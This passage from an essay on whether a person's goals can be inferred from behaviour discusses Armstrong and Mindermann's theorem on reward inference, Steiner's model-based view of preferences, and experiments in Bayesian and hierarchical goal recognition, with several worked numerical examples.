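Nielsen and Rehbeck are cautious about generalising from lotteries, though they raise the possibility that a health coach could make people better off by imposing consistency on what they eat. In their experiment, every prize was an amount of money up to $30 and every probability was known. The experimenters could also decide which outcomes were the same, and they treated winning $5 as the same outcome whatever else the person might have won.

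People's choices about their friends can seem inconsistent without their agreeing that they made a mistake. Suppose a woman who teaches reading cancels a lesson to visit a friend in hospital. A month later she misses another friend's birthday to give a lesson, and a month after that she goes to a birthday party instead of visiting the hospital. Her choices seem to form a cycle. When somebody points this out, she may admit a mistake and say that she should have gone to the hospital, or she may deny one because it was a fiftieth birthday and the friend in hospital was nearly well. The evidence on transitivity suggests that many people dislike cycles once they agree that the options are the same, but in a friendship people usually dispute whether they are the same.

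People can also show the Allais pattern in career choices. A teacher might keep a secure post rather than leave it for a better one that could fall through, yet apply for the better post when both are long shots. She has more reason to fear regret than a student gambling a few euros, because losing a job she already had could hurt her family and her confidence. Even if people learned to correct the pattern in small gambles, it wouldn't follow that she should too.

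To settle the dispute about gambles, researchers would have to test people who understand independence well enough to work out what it requires in unfamiliar choices. If these people read the best arguments on both sides and still choose A and D a month later, defenders of coherence should accept that they don't hold independence as a standard. Opponents should concede if most of the group choose consistently a month later with no rule on the screen, and a comparison group taught the opposite rule doesn't follow it. For careers and friendships, researchers could show people apparent clashes between choices recorded in their own diaries, then count how often they regret one of the choices and how often they explain why the situations were different.

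## Can a person's goals be inferred from behaviour?

People can say which of their choices they regret, but an observer who only watches them has to work out which choices were mistakes. Suppose a shopper buys chocolate every Friday. He may want it, or he may lack the self-control to eat as well as he wants to. To infer his goal from his purchases, the observer has to know how well he pursues his goals, which she can't judge without already knowing what they are.

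### A commuter who may want nothing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't break this circle. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, together with a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all his skills, biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy π if:

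p(R) = π

The observer in their setup already knows the person's whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise, so she can learn nothing by watching him longer.

Suppose a man takes the bus when it rains and cycles when it's dry. These three explanations fit him perfectly:

| Reward for what he does | Reward for the alternative | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
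| −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Follows the same policy whatever the rewards are |

In the first row he gets what he wants every morning, in the second he gets what he least wants, and in the third he wants nothing. The first reward function is the one that can make any behaviour look like maximising. Someone who wanted to help him might give him a bus pass if they believed the first explanation, and take his pass away if they believed the second.

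The fixed policy in the third row fits any reward function, since the planner ignores the rewards. So the man's behaviour doesn't rule out any goal. More careful accounts of his biases don't escape the problem either. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Every account of what he wants and how he falls short therefore has a twin in which he wants the opposite.

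A helper can't hedge against this ignorance very well. A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible result under a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function consistent with the evidence is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

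Other ambiguities about rewards are less serious. The unit of reward is arbitrary, as it is for utility, but this is harmless. If a man always takes the bus in the rain, he may like buses or dislike getting wet, but an observer can find out which by watching him on a dry day. The three explanations of the commuter's behaviour are harder to deal with because they predict the same behaviour every day but call for different kinds of help.

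### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Any explanation of the man's policy contains enough information to reproduce the policy, because one can run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. But the explanation with no reward is only the policy plus a line or two of code:

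length of "fixed policy, no reward" ≤ length of the policy + a little ≤ length of any explanation + a little more

The explanations in the other two rows of the commuter's table are nearly as short, so all three are close to the simplest possible. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to separate the man's goals from his errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a buyer's behaviour would have to state the size of this bias for each purchase. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, as Savage and Allais did, so the account needs information that the policy doesn't contain.

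This part of the argument is persuasive but isn't a proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann state its conclusion as a conjecture. The problem of the opposite goal doesn't depend on that conjecture, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program's length. The twin might be a few symbols longer in one programming language and shorter in another, but the man's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either language.

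Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a fixed policy runs at least as fast as a planner that has to evaluate a reward function. One could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three explanations of the commuter's behaviour, but it still allows an explanation that uses a fixed policy for half the situations and an artificial reward for the rest.

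Yet people constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. These assumptions can't come from observation alone.

Evidence about how a person decides can also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If we could see that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and would have folded had it been low, we could conclude that she wanted the money. If she estimated it from Bob's confidence and called because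 it was low, we could conclude that she wanted him to win.

Reading Alice's mind in this way requires knowing which of her thoughts are about cards and which are about Bob. Variable names may help to tell them apart in a program, but a brain has no such labels. An observer could also watch her play when she already knows Bob's hand, but would still have to assume that she isn't trying to bring about what she least wants.

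### Preferences that belong to a model

Steiner accepts that inferred preferences depend on how the observer models the person, but he doesn't think one model has to be the true one. In his view, a preference is part of a simplified model of a person, and it is *competent* if that model is useful for predicting what the person does across a wide range of situations, especially those the person expects to face.

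One example is a person's preference for two bananas over one. The preference is competent if it reliably predicts what the person will choose. It is incompetent if their answer depends on how someone words the question or on whether they hear the arguments for or against bananas first, and if it doesn't help explain their other preferences. In that case, it wouldn't be a useful way to model them, even if they said they preferred two.

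Steiner suggests scoring a model by how many bits it saves in predicting the person, minus the bits needed to describe it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer wants to predict 100 choices between one banana and two. If she can only guess, recording the choices takes 100 bits. If "prefers two" is right 95% of the time, recording them takes about 29 bits, a saving of 71. If the preference takes 15 bits to describe, its score is 56 bits. If it is right only 60% of the time, it saves about 3 bits, which is less than the 15 needed to describe it, so it isn't worth adding.

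Whether a person competently prefers something depends on whether the preference explains how he acts and reacts, not on whether he gets what he wants. A man who has only ever had one banana at a time can still competently prefer two, if that preference explains how he has reacted to having only one.

Steiner also discusses trainers who gave their dolphins a fish for every piece of rubbish they brought from the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it up so they could deliver more pieces. A simple model of the pool needs only the amount of rubbish, the deliveries and the fish. In that model, the trainers want a clean pool and the dolphins want fish. Assuming that the trainers wanted a pool full of scraps would predict the trainers' behaviour much worse. Steiner calls a preference one-sided when the evidence favours one side this heavily.

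He compares preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is useful within certain limits, even though it doesn't describe every particle. Likewise, a preference for two bananas can be useful without being part of a complete account of the man who has it.

The models behind a person's stated preferences can conflict because they divide up life at different scales. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he is using a model that divides his day into large activities, such as dancing, taking a bus or playing a computer game. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is using a model of brief sensations. Satisfying the second preference as fully as possible might mean staying at home to eat sugar and never going dancing. He thinks this would obviously be wrong, so he also has preferences about how to resolve the conflict, which he calls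 *meta-preferences*.

In unfamiliar situations, it matters how the models are combined. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food, nine of which rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10 while the last rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, far above the 9 that all ten give a familiar meal. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic ratings and choose the familiar meal, because he thinks the models are all partial descriptions that stop working outside familiar conditions. Averaging would be reasonable if one of the models were correct and we didn't know which.

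### What competence leaves open

The bit-counting score doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A model in which the man prefers one banana but always chooses what he likes less makes the same predictions as the model in which he prefers two, and is about as short. Steiner avoids such results by allowing only models shaped like an agent, with something like human limitations. But he calls defining that set "somewhat magical", meaning that it ought to be possible but he doesn't know how to do it.

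He also relies on common sense for the limitations. He could physically make the movements that would cure cancer, but his not making them is no evidence that he likes cancer. The model therefore needs a list of the actions really available to him. *Goodhart: Endgame* adds other unsolved problems, such as how to compare preferences between models that describe the world differently, and how to turn people's meta-preferences into changes in how a system learns from them.

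Steiner has the observer look for a "fuzzy blob of values" that one could reasonably attribute to a person, rather than one set of true values. This changes the problem without refuting the theorem. He credits Armstrong with much of this picture, including the idea that human preferences are underdefined. But Armstrong would build an imperfect utility function with existing tools, while Steiner is more interested in finding tools that could learn the whole structure of the models.

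The approach works better for wanting bananas than for wanting to do good. Steiner notes that people can be vague about the values they care about most and quite consistent about trivial ones. In her first month, the woman who wants to do good may be easier to predict from her dislike of early mornings than from any theory of what she thinks is good. Steiner replies that if a preference barely helps predict someone, it can hardly be very important. That seems premature for a goal she has only started to form, since it may predict little now but a great deal next year.

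### Learning from people who run out of keys

An observer can make progress in inferring a person's goals by assuming a specific model of how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person searches a limited number of possibilities, acts on the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

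In one maze, a player wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. He uses his first key on a door that brings him closer to the gem, then finds he can't open the next one. He should have collected two other keys first. An observer who assumed he planned perfectly would have trouble explaining why he would do this if he wanted the blue gem. If she assumed he planned only a few steps ahead, she could treat the mistake as evidence that he wanted it.

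Their program keeps a set of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a plan the player might have made so far. After each move, the program gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. The program extends a plan only when the player reaches the plan's end, so it never has to solve the whole maze for each goal in advance.

They compared it with a baseline that is often described as rational, though it allows for errors. The baseline works out how valuable every action is for each goal, then assumes that people usually choose good actions and sometimes slip at random. In large environments it often couldn't finish this calculation. The researchers therefore added a version that knew the player's path in advance, which wouldn't be possible when watching someone live. The percentages below show how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter of the player's path and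 after three quarters:

| Task | Short-sighted planning | Baseline | Baseline given the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Keys and gems, 3 goals | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Attacks on computers, 20 goals | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

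The large gaps between the first two columns are mostly due to the baseline's unfinished calculations. By the later point, the version given the path did better than the short-sighted model in every task. So these figures show that modelling limited planning saves a lot of computation and often helps early on, but not that it always identifies goals more accurately.

The comparison with human observers gives better support for the assumption about planning. Eight people watched ten maze paths, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the short-sighted model's estimates and at 0.51 with those of the baseline given the path. When a player turned back for a second key, the observers changed their guess from the yellow gem to the blue one. The baseline still rated yellow as more likely, because it allows for random moves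 that undo earlier ones.

The program had an advantage in the accuracy tests because most of the inefficient paths came from the same planning model it assumed. The researchers also tested it on 150 paths per task from five people. Three-quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in the spelling task. When the researchers generated spelling data with a much cruder planner, it ranked the true goal first only 43% of the time.

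None of this conflicts with the theorem, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the program a short list of possible goals and assumed that players search towards their goals. If they had assumed that players search away from their goals, the program would have inferred different goals from the same paths.

### Bad driving or not wanting to win

In the comments on context agents, Steiner raised a harder case, in which he wants to win a racing game but loses because he drives badly. He thought a model might be able to tell from his driving that he wanted to do well but lacked the skill, if the data were varied enough to show that he drives badly whatever he is trying to do. The model could then take his poor driving as given and look for the simplest goal that explains the rest of his behaviour.

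Suppose a driver hits the barrier on 30% of corners in races. He may be clumsy, or he may be a skilled driver who doesn't care about races. The two explanations fit the races equally well. Now he plays a delivery game in which he earns money for undamaged parcels, and he hits the barrier on 6 corners out of 20. If a clumsy driver has a 30% chance of hitting the barrier at each corner and a skilled driver who is trying has a 5% chance, this result is about 650 times as likely if he is clumsy as it is if he is skilled and trying.

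But a clumsy driver can also be indifferent to winning. To find out, the observer needs choices that don't depend on how well he steers, such as whether he takes a shortcut at a fork or stops to look at the view. Say a clumsy driver who wants to win takes the shortcut 90% of the time, and a clumsy sightseer takes it half the time. If he takes it at 9 forks out of 10, the evidence favours wanting to win by about 40 to 1. (All these figures are invented.)

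A model can therefore separate the two explanations, provided his skill carries over from one game to another. But some people drive worse when they badly want to win, because they get nervous. If the model places no limits on how skill can depend on the goal, it can attribute every crash to nerves or to indifference, and the deliveries no longer help to separate the explanations. His choices at the forks still help, unless nerves affect those too.

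Steiner also asked whether the model could learn that he was able to picture a good performance. The crashes and shortcuts can be evidence that he was trying to finish quickly, but they don't show whether he could picture a well-driven lap. Replays might help, because if he keeps watching one corner and then practises it, he probably has a standard that his driving doesn't yet meet.

### Goals nobody listed in advance

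In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues asked 100 people to guess which English word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. There were between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the blocks, compared with only three possible goals in the maze.

The model first generates words that could complete the letters already stacked, then checks whether a sensible person trying to spell each word would have made the moves so far. If the stack reads "ink", the model may generate "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the unused P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to take the T off to use the P.

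The model's guesses scored about 0.35 for similarity to people's guesses, where 1 means identical. A method that considered every word scored 0.31, and guessing from the letters alone scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other, so the model did not fully capture how people guess. It matched people best when it kept only two hypotheses at a time. Like people, it was sometimes slow to drop a word suggested by misleading early moves.

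This is a plausible account of how people infer goals without listing every possible one. They share a set of likely goals and a rough idea of sensible planning, much as Armstrong and Mindermann supposed. The account also suggests why they might misread someone with unusual goals, since they can't check a goal they never think of.

Some recent systems generate more of their hypotheses automatically. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to suggest what a person might prefer, then weighs the suggestions against her actions. In its tests, restaurants may be closed, so she may not end up at the one she wanted. *AutoToM* (2025) also revises the model of the person, for instance by changing which beliefs and goals it includes. That is closer to what Steiner wants, but it still assumes that the person acts rationally given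 those beliefs and goals.

Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, infer goals that people pursue through subtasks. In their kitchen test, a cook may be making any of more than 1,000 combinations of starters, main dishes and desserts. Their method measures how far the cook has departed from the best plan for each meal, whereas an older method searches for the most efficient plan that includes everything the cook has done.

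Suppose the best plan for soup takes 4 steps, but the cook's actions fit only a 6-step plan for soup or a 7-step plan for stew. The older method picks soup because that plan is shorter. But a cook making soup would have wasted two steps, while a cook making stew would have wasted none, since stew takes at least 7. If each wasted step makes an action sequence less likely by a factor of about 2.7, as in a simplified version of the newer method, stew is about seven times as likely as soup.

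The fuller version also models how the cook breaks down tasks and orders the steps. After 40% of the actions, it ranked the right meal first 44.0% of the time, compared with 32.6% for the older method. After 80%, the older method was ahead, with 91.5% to the fuller version's 80.3%. The cooks were computer programs that took the most efficient route, which suited the older method, whereas the fuller version was designed for less strictly efficient behaviour. The simplified version, which also favours efficient plans, reached 91.3%.

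Goal inference can also fail when a person does something unrelated to their goal. Zhang and colleagues considered a cook who added milk to a second pot while making spaghetti carbonara. The older method inferred that he was also making vanilla pudding. When he instead added spaghetti to a third pot, it produced no explanation. The new framework can treat such actions as irrelevant and still give carbonara some probability, but the researchers had no planning program that could test this fully.

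An action that seems stray can also be a sign that a person's goal is broadening. Suppose the woman who teaches reading begins helping her pupils with letters from the council. A model whose only goal for her is teaching reading could treat this as noise or add a separate goal to explain it, but it could not represent that her idea of helping her pupils had broadened.

### Whether richer models help

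Richer models make goals easier to infer when the extra detail has to explain many kinds of behaviour at once. For example, a single account of a driver's clumsiness that covers races, deliveries and parking leaves less room for odd theories about what he wants in races. Goals become harder to infer when each new case can be explained separately. A model with enough biases can fit a shopper's behaviour whether he wants chocolate, wants to avoid it but has no self-control, or wants to avoid it but forgets this on Fridays.

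Connections between goals can supply some of the missing constraints. De Font-Reaulx points out that he can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if the stranger has never come across one, because the stranger probably cares about his health. In another of his examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know that he hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. But the connections also depend on people's beliefs. Someone may value smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, and even a model that captures this doesn't determine whether a helper should buy him cigarettes.

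For goals that are already fixed, richer models probably help on balance, because people plan a few steps at a time and make the same kinds of mistake in different settings. Researchers could test this with the racing game by secretly asking some players to win, some to enjoy the scenery and some to lose while appearing to try. They could also give some players a faulty controller, which would lower their skill without changing their goal. A richer model helps if it identifies the assigned goals of new players on new tracks more often than a simple one does. If several rich models predict the driving equally well but disagree about who was trying to win, their extra detail has added possible explanations without helping to identify the players' goals.

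Nobody can assign the woman a finished version of doing good in the same way. Researchers could instead fit models to her choices in her first three months, ask her which of the inferred goals she accepts, and test which ones predict her behaviour over the following year. Suppose two models predict her first three months equally well and she accepts the goals inferred by both, but only one implies that she should help with the council letters. Her later choice would favour one model as a description of what she came to want, but it wouldn't show that she had wanted it all along.
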